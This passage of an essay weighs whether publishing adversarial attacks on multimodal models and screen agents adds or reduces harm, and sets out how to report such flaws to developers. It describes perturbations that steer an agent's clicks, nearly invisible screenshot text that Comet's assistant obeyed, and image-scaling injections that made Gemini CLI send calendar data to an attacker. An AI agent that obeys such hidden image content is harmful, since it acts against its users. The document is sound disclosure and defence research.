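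Cheaper automation could matter even more for perturbations. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said in 2022 that the main cost was engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than computing an adversarial example. Coding agents reduce this engineering cost, so a technique that was not worth a criminal's time in 2022 may become worthwhile even if the technique itself does not improve.

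A change in the number of targets can have the same effect. Suppose an attack takes $5,000 of work, succeeds against 2% of the agents that see the image, and earns $20 each time. If 1,000 agents see the image, the expected income is only $400, so the attack loses money. If 100,000 see it, the expected income is $40,000. Someone who counted attacks while there were few agents would have found none, but could not have inferred from this what would happen once there were many.

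The forecast could be wrong. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues found nothing close to that. Google's forecast also concerns written instructions, and attackers will have little reason to switch to perturbed images while a hidden sentence or a blurred logo works.

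Attackers would have more reason to switch from text to altered images if filters for malicious text improved, or if they wanted something text cannot easily provide, such as getting a forbidden picture past an automated reviewer. The scam advertisement that Unit 42 found shows that somebody is already trying to deceive AI reviewers, and a reviewer that examines images gives that person a reason to alter them.

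Attackers' past use of published attacks is a better guide to the next few months than to the whole time those attacks remain available. Few people used screen agents when Gao and colleagues presented their work in 2024, but attackers can still read the paper several years later, when many more agents are in use.

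## Estimating whether publication adds or reduces harm

Defenders have those same years to read the paper, so whether publication does harm overall depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list the factors a researcher should compare in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They think publishing flaws in ordinary software often improves security, but are much less confident that publishing AI research does. Attacks on image-reading models share features with both.

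### What each side gains

Shevlane and Dafoe begin with what attackers would have learned without publication, which they call counterfactual possession. An attacker might work out the method alone or hear about it from another attacker. The more likely this is, the less harm publishing the method adds.

Researchers also often argue that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every team can use it to excuse its own paper. A single team may reasonably object that it can hold back only its own work. The rule suits conference organisers and reviewers better because they decide for many papers at once.

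Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the method but not to discover it. Who falls into this zone depends on what is released. Finished code mostly helps people with little skill, since an expert could write it from the paper.

Publishing the 2024 attack on grounding probably could have helped only a small group of attackers, those who could program the attack but hadn't thought of targeting a model's bounding boxes. Other researchers were already disturbing vision encoders in 2023, so a specialist could have worked out the simplest version quickly. Someone who can't program would have got little from the formulas.

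The same questions apply to defenders. A paper may give them an idea for a defence, or it may only warn them of the attack, which is useless if they already knew about it. Developers have known about adversarial perturbations for about a decade, so they learn little from another paper unless it demonstrates a new consequence, such as making a model click a checkout button. The paper's value then depends on how many people work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone at risk.

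Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a whole line of research, because later work often removes the limitations of an early paper. Gao and colleagues could seldom move a bounding box from one object to another, which might have reassured a reviewer in 2024. Two years later, Ran and Zhao steered roughly half of all clicks to an element they had chosen.

The framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, including faster progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper that does badly on this comparison may still deserve publication.

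### Why software may be a poor guide

AI researchers took many of their ideas about disclosure from computer security. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing text, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Security researchers use that term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics of the delay also borrowed from computer security, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat.

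Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments hold in computer security because of particular facts about software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy achieves little.

Publication can have very different effects where these facts don't hold. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant replacing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing was normal, but locksmiths called the decision irresponsible.

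Shevlane and Dafoe worry most about misuse of AI that exploits ordinary human habits. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

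Their argument concerns people who use AI against other people, so it doesn't apply directly to attacks on an AI model. An MLLM is a digital system, which should be easier to change than a social habit. But the weakness itself resembles the master key more than a programming mistake, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The model's sensitivity to tiny changes is spread across the same learned numbers that let it recognise a dog, so altering them may make it worse at recognising dogs.

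### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the factors interact. Suppose researchers have just found an attack. Without their paper, attackers would find it in month 12, and defenders would notice it six months later. A fix takes three months once defenders learn of the attack. The calculation stops after 36 months.

If the fix is complete, immediate publication gives attackers three months before the fix arrives. If the researchers say nothing, attackers start in month 12 and the fix arrives in month 21, so they have nine months. If the researchers tell the developer privately and publish three months later, attackers have no time before the fix arrives.

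If there is no fix, publication gives attackers all 36 months, and silence gives them 24.

Many real remedies fall in between. Suppose defenders can apply a partial remedy as soon as they learn of the attack, and it removes a share $r$ of the harm. Counting harm in months of attack at full strength, publication and silence come out equal when

$$36(1-r) = 6 + 18(1-r)$$

With publication, attackers have 36 months of attacks weakened by the remedy. Without it, they have six months at full strength, before defenders notice, and then 18 months of weakened attacks. If the remedy removes a fraction $r$ of each month's harm, the two totals are equal when $36(1 - r) = 6 + 18(1 - r)$, which gives $r = 2/3$. Publication therefore reduces total harm only if the remedy removes more than two thirds of the monthly harm.

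| Remedy | Publish at once | Say nothing | Tell developer, publish after 3 months | Tell developer, never publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete fix after 3 months | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Removes 90% of harm | 3.6 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Removes two thirds | 12 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Removes half | 18 | 15 | 16.5 | 12 |
| None | 36 | 24 | 33 | 24 |

Telling the developer and never publishing does at least as well as any other option in every row. The example is too favourable to secrecy because it assumes that one developer can protect everyone and will act without public pressure. When strangers have downloaded the model, the researchers don't know whom to tell, and publication may be the only way to reach them.

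The example also assumes that attackers start using a paper at full strength on the day it appears. The evidence on observed use of such attacks suggests otherwise. Let $u$ be the level of attacks that the paper causes before attackers would have found the method alone, as a fraction of full strength. Let $T$ be the month in which they would have found it and $D$ the number of months before defenders notice. The remedy then has to remove at least this share of the harm for publication to break even:

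$$r^{*} = \frac{uT}{uT + D}$$

With $T = 12$, $D = 6$ and full uptake, the remedy has to remove two thirds of the harm, as before. It has to remove only 50% if uptake is half as strong, and about 17% if uptake is a tenth as strong.

Uptake can also be higher than the example assumes. If a paper is so easy to use that it doubles the number of attackers for the whole 36 months, the remedy has to remove 89% of the harm. The threshold for the same attack can therefore range from 17% to 89%, depending on how many people use the paper. Researchers usually cannot measure that number before they publish.

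If there is no remedy, any use of the attack in the first year adds harm. A researcher can still defend publication by arguing that people will stop relying on the model for important tasks. In the example, this counts as a partial remedy, and it works only if users act on the warning.

### What can be fixed in an image-reading model

A developer can try to remove the weakness from the model by retraining it on attacked images. The usual method, adversarial training, solves

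$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(F_\theta(X+\delta),\, Y_{\text{true}}\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the training images. The inner part looks for the most damaging change to each image within the budget $\varepsilon$, and the outer part adjusts the model to answer correctly anyway. The developer in effect attacks the model throughout its training, which makes training slower and more expensive.

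Adversarial training gives incomplete protection and somewhat reduces accuracy on normal inputs. It prepares the model for small changes up to a chosen limit, but a pasted decoy icon changes some pixels far more than that. A survey cited in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* found that defences with mathematical guarantees often work on smaller models but do not scale well to larger ones. Another survey cited there found that defending against one kind of attack can weaken the model's privacy or its resistance to other attacks. A developer who learns of a new grounding attack is therefore unlikely to have a complete fix three months later.

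Filtering the input is much quicker, because the developer can alter an image before the model receives it and leave the model alone. The attack studies from 2026 make it possible to compare such filters with the two-thirds threshold:

| Filter and test | Attack success without filter | With filter | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, steered clicks on UGround | 63% | about 4% | 94% |
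| Slight blur, descriptions by GPT-5.4 | 43% | 3% | 93% |
| Slight blur, descriptions by Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 29% | 65% |
| Slight blur, descriptions by Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 22% | 60% |
| Purification, descriptions by four open models | 88.6% | 42.7% | 52% |
| Compression, descriptions by four open models | 88.6% | 70.1% | 21% |

Some of these filters are well above the threshold and others well below it, and compression appears in both groups. A researcher therefore can't judge whether image-reading models in general are fixable, because the answer depends on the attack and the model.

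The figures also assume that attackers don't prepare for the filter. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a 2019 model that could write and detect fake news articles. Its developers found that articles that got past the detector were harder to detect afterwards unless they retrained the detector on many such articles.

A remedy that wears off can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the harm for a year, then only 30% after attackers adapt. Immediate publication then leads to as much harm as 18 months of full-strength attacks, compared with 11.4 months for silence. If the filter had kept working, the figures would have been 3.6 months for publication and 7.8 for silence.

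The developer of a screen agent can also limit what the agent can do. An agent without access to a payment card can't buy anything, wherever it clicks. The independent click check by Liu and colleagues is a more flexible version, though it also blocks some correct clicks. A fixed limit enforced by the surrounding software, such as a spending cap, has the advantage that an altered image can't get the agent past it. A fixed limit doesn't help with a content filter that describes a violent picture as sheep, because the wrong description is itself the harm.

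Publication accounts for only part of the benefit of such limits. Even without an attacker, agents click the wrong thing often enough that a careful developer should restrict them. A paper helps if it leads a developer to add limits they would otherwise have left out.

### Copies that nobody updates

Even a good fix for an open-weight model may not reach the people who use it. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) also expect flaws in such models to spread, because many products build on the same general-purpose model.

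Their main concern was people who misuse powerful models, who have good reason to refuse an update that restores the safeguards. A shop whose assistant clicks the wrong button is a victim and would presumably want the update. If the shop doesn't install it, the more likely reason is that it never heard about the update, or that it has adapted the model and would have to repeat that work.

The worked example can include such copies. Assume a complete fix after three months, but with a share $q$ of all use on copies that nobody updates. Average exposure is then $3 + 33q$ months with immediate publication and $9 + 15q$ months with silence, so immediate publication results in less exposure when $q$ is below one third. With three months' private notice before publication, average exposure is $33q$ months, which is less than with silence when $q$ is below one half.

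A developer can't easily find out $q$, since downloaded copies don't send information back. A high $q$ may not matter much for a research model that few products use, such as MiniGPT-v2, because little depends on the copies. But it could determine whether publication adds or reduces harm when an open model is used in thousands of shopping assistants.

Companies can still put filters and limits around an old copy of a model without the developer's help, but they need to know that there is a problem. This is a reason to publish advice about defences even when researchers withhold details of the attack.

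### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) records that the hosting company DreamHost had installed the fixes across its entire network by the next day. Companies that use visual grounding models have no such fix to install, because no model locates objects correctly under every small perturbation.

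Software repair also leaves gaps, though. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* reports that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix. Servers that still run them are in much the same position as old copies of an open-weight model. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the maintainers patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

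The case also shows that private notice may not eliminate exposure. On 17 October, four days before the fixes, someone tried to use the flaws against a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attackers. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned about them. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many more attempts followed soon after the release.

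The damage still seems to have been smaller than many people feared. The security company Wiz saw a limited number of attempts in its data. Tsai quotes one explanation, that the attack works on a quiet test server but rarely on a busy one, where other visitors' requests disturb the order of events it depends on. The same gap between laboratory and deployment makes grounding attacks hard to assess. But some attackers succeeded, and the security company Dream reported an apparently AI-assisted campaign that took full control of 25 servers by combining PHP2Shell with another flaw.

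Secrecy had not led to a quick repair either. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that one of the flaws dates back to a security audit in 2024. The maintainers could not agree on a fix because each option risked breaking other software or creating a new problem. Nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to run code, and the few people who understood that part of PHP were busy, so work on it kept stalling.

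Maintainers can easily put off fixing a weakness that nobody has exploited. This is a good reason to build working attacks and show them to the maintainers, but a weaker reason to publish them, since a demonstration can be private.

### Whether attack papers produce defences

People who publish attacks often say that their work will lead to defences. Gao and colleagues hoped, more modestly, to make practitioners pay more attention to robustness. If publishing attacks does lead to defences across the field, there should be a substantial body of defence research alongside the attacks.

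In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang classified each work cited in 16 review papers on AI security and privacy by its main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or about five attack papers for every four defence papers.

That imbalance is smaller than the complaint about too many attack papers might suggest, and it depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, while a review of certified robustness (defences with mathematical guarantees) cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before duplicates are removed, the overall ratio of attack to defence papers is about 1.4 to 1. It would be 1.1 to 1 without the black-box review and 1.9 to 1 without the certified robustness review.

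The imbalance is much stronger at conferences on computer vision, the field closest to grounding attacks:

| Conference | Main subject | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.0 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.0 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.6 |
| USENIX Security | Computer security | 3.5 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
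| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |

The ratios for ECCV and ICCV are so round that they may be based on only a few defence papers, but attack papers outnumber defence papers at all three vision conferences. Zhang suggests that attacks became a standard way to test vision models, while defences often struggled to remain credible.

Defence research is also harder to publish than attack research. An attack paper succeeds if the attack works once, against one model, under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attacks, including ones designed to defeat it, without making the model slower or less accurate. Even a defence that meets these expectations may look temporary, because a later attack could break it.

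A count of papers can't establish whether attacks cause defences. One good defence may work against a hundred attacks, so a lopsided count need not be a concern. A field could also produce equal numbers of attacks and defences without anyone using the defences. All the papers came from the bibliographies of reviews, so the count partly reflects what reviewers chose to cite.

The most important objection is that companies may have defences they never publish. They have good reasons to protect their models but few to describe how, whereas an academic who finds an attack has every reason to write about it. Zhang acknowledges this. One of the 16 reviews, on the theft of models from phones and other devices, reported that its researchers knew of no industry defences against several kinds of attack. This could mean either that there are none or that companies have not disclosed them.

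An unpublished defence counts as much as a published one when estimating harm, if it protects users. If a provider reads an attack paper and quietly adds a filter, publication was worthwhile for its customers. But other companies learn nothing from the filter, and those that run downloaded models may need the information most. Zhang similarly argues that private engineering does not give the field a shared understanding of what works.

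Another reply is that enough defences have already been published, but too few are used in products. A company may not want a filter that blurs small text, or a check that interrupts one correct click in nine. If that is the obstacle, more papers on attacks or defences will not remove it. An attack paper could still help by measuring how much protection an existing, low-overhead defence provides, as Ran and Zhao did with compression.

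### When AI can find the attack itself

Secrecy protects people only until attackers find the method themselves, and AI systems can shorten that time. In the PHP case, a review by AI companies in August 2026 led people to take both flaws seriously, and agents such as Mako already produce working break-ins. Automated search should work at least as well for attacks on images, since a program can alter a screenshot, run an open model on it and check where the click lands, thousands of times.

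AI also makes it easier to use a paper that contains no code. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020, someone who couldn't program had little use for a page of formulas. A coding agent can now turn many such pages into a working program. AI therefore widens the Goldilocks zone at the lower end, because less skilled people can apply what they read, but narrows it at the upper end, because more people can discover the method without the paper.

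How better AI affects the worked example depends on whom it speeds up. If attackers would find the method in month 3 instead of month 12, and defenders still need six months to notice, the remedy has to remove only a third of the harm for publication to break even. But if defenders also become four times as fast and notice after six weeks, the threshold returns to two thirds. Better AI is therefore a reason to publish only if it helps attackers find weaknesses more than it helps defenders notice attacks.

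The largest developers may benefit from this change. They can run their own agents on a closed model with full knowledge of its parameters, which an outside attacker lacks. Shevlane and Dafoe thought in 2020 that large technology companies were the defenders most likely to discover a weakness independently. If such a company would have found the attack before any criminal did, it didn't need the paper. But a small firm with a downloaded model and no security team may get no warning other than a public one.

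Repairs may not speed up as much as the discovery of flaws. About two months passed between the review in August and the PHP fixes in October. The earlier delays came from disagreement about which fix would do the least damage, and better tools for finding flaws do not settle that. In the worked example, three months' private notice eliminated exposure because attackers would not have found the method for a year. If they would find it in month 2, users would be exposed for a month before the fix arrived, even if the secret were kept perfectly.

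## Reporting the weakness to developers

Private notice protects users only if somebody receives the report, understands it and acts on it. Security researchers have an established routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They reproduce the flaw, work out whom it affects, report it privately, agree on a publication date with the developer, check the fix, and publish. This routine developed around ordinary software, where a flaw usually behaves the same way every time and it is usually clear who is responsible for fixing it. A grounding weakness in an MLLM, however, may appear in one run and not in the next, and it may affect many companies' products.

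### Reproducing a flaw that comes and goes

A developer who receives a report normally starts by trying the attack. Many MLLMs choose their words partly at random, so the same altered screenshot can produce a wrong click in one run and a correct click in the next. Suppose an image misdirects the model in 30% of runs. An engineer who tries it three times will see nothing wrong 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and may close the report. With ten tries, that chance falls to about 3%. Researchers should therefore state how many times they ran each image and how often the attack worked.

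The attack success rate in a paper is usually the share of tasks on which the attack worked, not the chance that it will work again on a particular screenshot. Ran and Zhao's attack, for example, steered 45% of clicks on OS-Atlas. An attack that rarely works overall may still work every time on a few screenshots, and those are the most useful ones to send to the developer. The report should also give the rate across everything the researchers tested, or the developer will overestimate the danger.

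Some companies set a minimum success rate for reported attacks. OpenAI (2026) pays rewards for reports of attacker text that hijacks a user's agent, but only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time. An image that works in 14 of 20 runs has a measured rate of 70%, but its true rate could be as low as 48%. A few dozen more runs would show whether it meets the minimum.

The researcher also needs to record the date, the model version and the image size. A flaw that disappears after an unannounced update is hard to prove without dated logs.

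### Working out whom it affects

For Gao and colleagues, the obvious people to tell about the weakness were the developers of MiniGPT-v2, who could warn users or train a corrected version. But the most disruptive attack worked through the vision encoder, so other models with the same encoder might share the weakness. Companies that had built products on any of those models would also have wanted to know, and nobody keeps a list of such companies.

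Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call flaws that affect more than one developer "transferable". They say that many researchers who find one either don't report it or tell only one developer.

Warning many developers doesn't guarantee a response either. The security researchers Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson warned a range of companies that a single invisible change to a text could disrupt their commercial language systems. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) report in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that the two received little response and that most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

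Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If 20 companies each have a 2% chance of leaking the details before publication, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%. It makes sense to give the details first to the few organisations that can protect the most people, such as the developer of a widely used encoder, and to send the others a warning that describes the danger without the method.

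Researchers can narrow down which developers to contact by running the attack on several open models on their own machines. They probably need to tell only one developer if it works on a single model, but if it works on most of them, they have reason to warn commercial providers too, even without having tested their services.

Private notice works worst for copies of open-weight models. The original developer and the website hosting the model can post a warning on the download page, but that warning would be public.

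### Finding someone to receive the report

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from lists published by the market research firm Gartner. They checked the companies' websites, search engines and bug bounty platforms, which run schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Ninety-six of the companies, or 36%, had no channel for reporting a security flaw, not even an email address. Only 48, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies.

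The paper's headline acceptance rates look much more encouraging, because they count only policies that mention a given type of attack:

| Type of attack | Mentions that accept reports | All mentions | Acceptance rate | Acceptances as a share of 264 vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 10 | 90% | 3.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 5 | 80% | 1.5% |
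| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% | 3.8% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) | 3 | 11 | 27% | 1.1% |

The 80% for adversarial examples is the most relevant figure here, because that category includes perturbations like those of Gao and colleagues. It rests on five mentions, and a sixth that was a refusal would have lowered it to 67%. The last column is too pessimistic, because a company may accept such reports under its general rules. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI rules in its policy but still fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code.

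Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 companies).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain in some detail which AI flaws they want to hear about. Another 29 simply add AI products or attack types to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.
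- **Silent (115 companies).** They accept security reports but have no AI rules of their own. For 49 of them, the bug bounty platform that hosts their policy has added a category for AI flaws, so a researcher can at least file the report under a suitable heading.
- **Restrictive (103 companies).** Only seven of these refuse AI reports outright. The other 96 are the companies with no reporting channel at all, so "restrictive" is a rather misleading name for a group that may consist largely of young firms that haven't got round to it.

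Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science and machine learning platforms. A researcher who finds a flaw in a small company's shopping assistant may therefore have more success reporting it to the developer of the underlying model, if the company reveals which model it uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies either forward such reports or name their model supplier.

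Vendors' reasons for refusing AI reports are a useful guide to writing one. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said the problem could not be reproduced. Four others accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the problem directly. Researchers reporting a grounding weakness can answer most of these objections by including repeated runs, a comparison with unaltered images and an example of a wrong click that has consequences. They can't promise a complete patch, but they can suggest something the developer could do now.

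### What four large developers accept

A misdirected click does not fit the usual categories of report, because nobody has broken into a server or stolen data, and the model has not produced forbidden text. The four largest recipients of such reports have different rules for it.

Google has the clearest published rule. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* include a perturbation in scope if an attacker can use it to "reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control" and gain something by it. A wrong answer with no feasible path to harm is out of scope. A picture that reliably gets past an abuse filter is therefore a much better candidate than one that makes an object detector misplace the box around a dog. A picture that makes an agent click the wrong button is somewhere in between, because the agent is not itself a security control, but a check that the click bypasses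 might be.

Google (2023) published that rule in October 2023, and it was still in force in March 2025. In October 2025, the company launched a dedicated reward programme for AI products. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that two of Google's security managers admitted the scope of its AI rewards "wasn't always clear". Researchers should check the new programme's rules before relying on the older wording. According to SecurityWeek, one panel now reviews both abuse and security reports and pays whichever reward is higher, so researchers don't have to decide which category a problem belongs to.

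Microsoft (2023) added AI flaws to the scale it uses to rate the severity of reported flaws. The scale's "inference manipulation" category covers flaws that let someone manipulate a model's response to individual requests without changing the model, which fairly describes a grounding attack. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which would lower the severity rating of an attack that needs full knowledge of the model.

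Under OpenAI's security bounty rules as of July 2024, researchers had to report model problems through a separate form and could not expect a reward. OpenAI (2025) also excludes model behaviour from its policy on CVE numbers, the identifiers that security teams use to track publicly known flaws. The safety reward programme that began in March 2026 is more promising. Its main category for agents concerns "attacker text", which a perturbation does not contain, but OpenAI also accepts reports of other potentially harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material. Flaws outside the listed categories may qualify case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and "discrete remediation steps". A weakness spread across a model's parameters is hard to fit to that last condition, so a researcher would do better to propose a confirmation step or a filter than to ask for a model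 without the flaw.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) invites good-faith reports of potential vulnerabilities in its systems, and the company has a separate email address for safety issues and jailbreaks. An attack that makes a model click the wrong thing could reasonably be reported through either channel. According to its support pages, Anthropic also runs a model safety bounty, but researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone who plans to publish a paper should read that agreement before joining.

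| Company | Most relevant rule | Likely treatment of a misdirected click without a data breach |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Perturbations count if they reliably mislead a security control | Depends on showing a feasible path to harm |
| Microsoft | Severity scale covers manipulated responses to single requests | Fits a named category, with severity still to be judged |
| OpenAI | Harmful agent actions count if the harm is plausible and material | Possible reward, more likely with a concrete remedy |
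| Anthropic | Separate channels for security and safety | Either channel is plausible |

In all four cases, researchers improve their chances by showing what the wrong answer leads to. For example, "The agent pressed the payment button when the user had asked it to change the quantity" gives a security team more to assess than "The model's accuracy fell by 58 points."

### Agreeing on a date

In software security, researchers commonly give a developer 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, which discourages delay. But a grounding weakness may have no complete fix, so researchers who wait for one might never publish.

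The researcher can instead tie the publication date to a partial remedy. The developer could use the 90 days to add a filter, require confirmation before payments and warn business customers, while it continues work on the model. The researcher and developer should also agree in advance on what would change the date. Evidence that criminals are already using the attack is a good reason to publish defensive advice sooner. The developer can more easily justify a request for more time if it can name the remaining work and say when it will finish.

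Under a reward programme, the company may decide when a researcher can publish. OpenAI's 2024 rules required researchers to keep a vulnerability confidential until the company authorised its release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. OpenAI did not guarantee that timing, so a student could reach a conference deadline without permission to publish. The company also withheld legal protection from anyone who used threats to get a response. Stating a planned publication date without demanding payment should not count as a threat, but researchers should raise the date before they accept a programme's terms.

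A timetable is harder to set when several developers' models share a weakness. If one developer adds a filter in two weeks and another needs four months, publishing on the first developer's schedule exposes the second developer's users to attack. Waiting for the slowest developer leaves people using unpatched products without a warning that might have changed how they use those products. No timetable solves this completely, but researchers can set one final date for all developers and grant extensions only to those making visible progress.

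### Two image-based reports from 2025

Brave, a browser company, has published an account, with dates, of how it reported an image-based weakness. Its researchers were studying Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Users could take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how an attacker could put text on the page that was too faint for a person to notice. The assistant read the hidden text and treated it as commands, which it could then carry out with its browser tools.

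The researchers found the problem and reported it to Perplexity on 1 October 2025. The next day, they told the company they intended to disclose it publicly. They published the details on 21 October, 20 days after the report. Their timeline does not mention a reply or a fix.

In the same article, Chaikin and Sahib disclosed a related flaw in another AI browser, Fellou, which they had reported on 20 August, 62 days before publication. They withheld a third flaw, in Opera Neon, at its developer's request and published it later. The team could give three companies three different notice periods within a few months because the flaws were separate. If a single perturbation had worked on all three browsers, publishing it for one would have exposed the other two.

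Brave also competes with these companies and was developing its own browsing agent, which gave it a commercial incentive to publicise their flaws. Researchers in that position have good reason to explain how they chose the notice period, although the incentive doesn't cast doubt on Brave's demonstrations.

Earlier that year, Perplexity had patched another flaw in Comet, which Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security*. The flaw involved instructions hidden in web text, and according to news coverage, retesting showed that the patch was incomplete.

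The second case is better known but has fewer dates. On 21 August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. Many products shrink large images before a model processes them, and the attack uses images that look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions once shrunk. The researchers used such an image to make Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, send a user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The attack also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an assistant from another company.

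Trail of Bits does not state when it told any of these companies about the problem, what they replied, or whether they fixed it. According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, an automated summary of press coverage, Google did not consider the problem a vulnerability in its default configuration, because the user would first have to override safety settings. Trail of Bits had also used a default configuration, but it was Zapier's. Zapier connects the assistant to other programs, and its default configuration approved every action without asking the user. Each company could therefore point to a part of the system that it did not control. Researchers who report weaknesses in screen agents will often face the same problem, because the model, the agent software and the connected services may come from different companies.

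The image-scaling flaw should be easier to fix than a grounding weakness, because it depends on a specific step outside the model. Trail of Bits recommends that developers avoid shrinking images and limit the size of uploads instead. If they have to shrink an image, they should show the user what the model will receive. They should also require confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

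Some of this advice conflicts with Anthropic's recommendation to shrink screenshots, which may also help against small perturbations. A preview is impractical for an agent that takes a new screenshot after every click. Asking for confirmation is the most widely useful recommendation, provided software outside the model decides when to ask.

### Checking the fix

Neither account includes a confirmed fix. If a researcher resends the original images and the target clicks correctly, that is very little evidence that the weakness is gone. An attacker computes each perturbation for particular models, so almost any update to the target could stop the original images from working, even if the weakness remains.

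A better check is to compute new perturbations after the update and apply them to screenshots the developer has not seen. If the developer added a filter, the researcher should account for it when computing the attack, as a competent attacker would. Suppose the original attack steered 31 of 200 clicks and the new one steers 12. The update has removed about 61% of the successes, a real improvement but far from a fix. The researcher should report both the reduction and the remaining successes, along with any loss of accuracy on ordinary screenshots.

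If the model is closed, the researcher should also ask the developer what it changed, because a filter on one product does not protect other products that use the same model.

### The legal position of the person testing

Testing a downloaded model on one's own computer carries little legal risk, but testing a live service can breach its terms of use, which often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Although companies may not have written these terms with research in mind, Cohen and Sherrets warn in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that broad readings of them deter people from looking for flaws.

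For most academics, losing an account is a more realistic threat than a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. It called for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

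Criminal prosecution is less of a worry for researchers in the United States than it used to be. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy binds only prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. It is also uncertain whether making a model misjudge an image always counts as security research.

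Researchers also sought an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, supported an exemption for good-faith AI research. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress rejected it on the advice of the Copyright Office, which concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption would not have stopped a company from banning a researcher's account. The government reconsiders exemptions every three years, so the next set is due in 2027.

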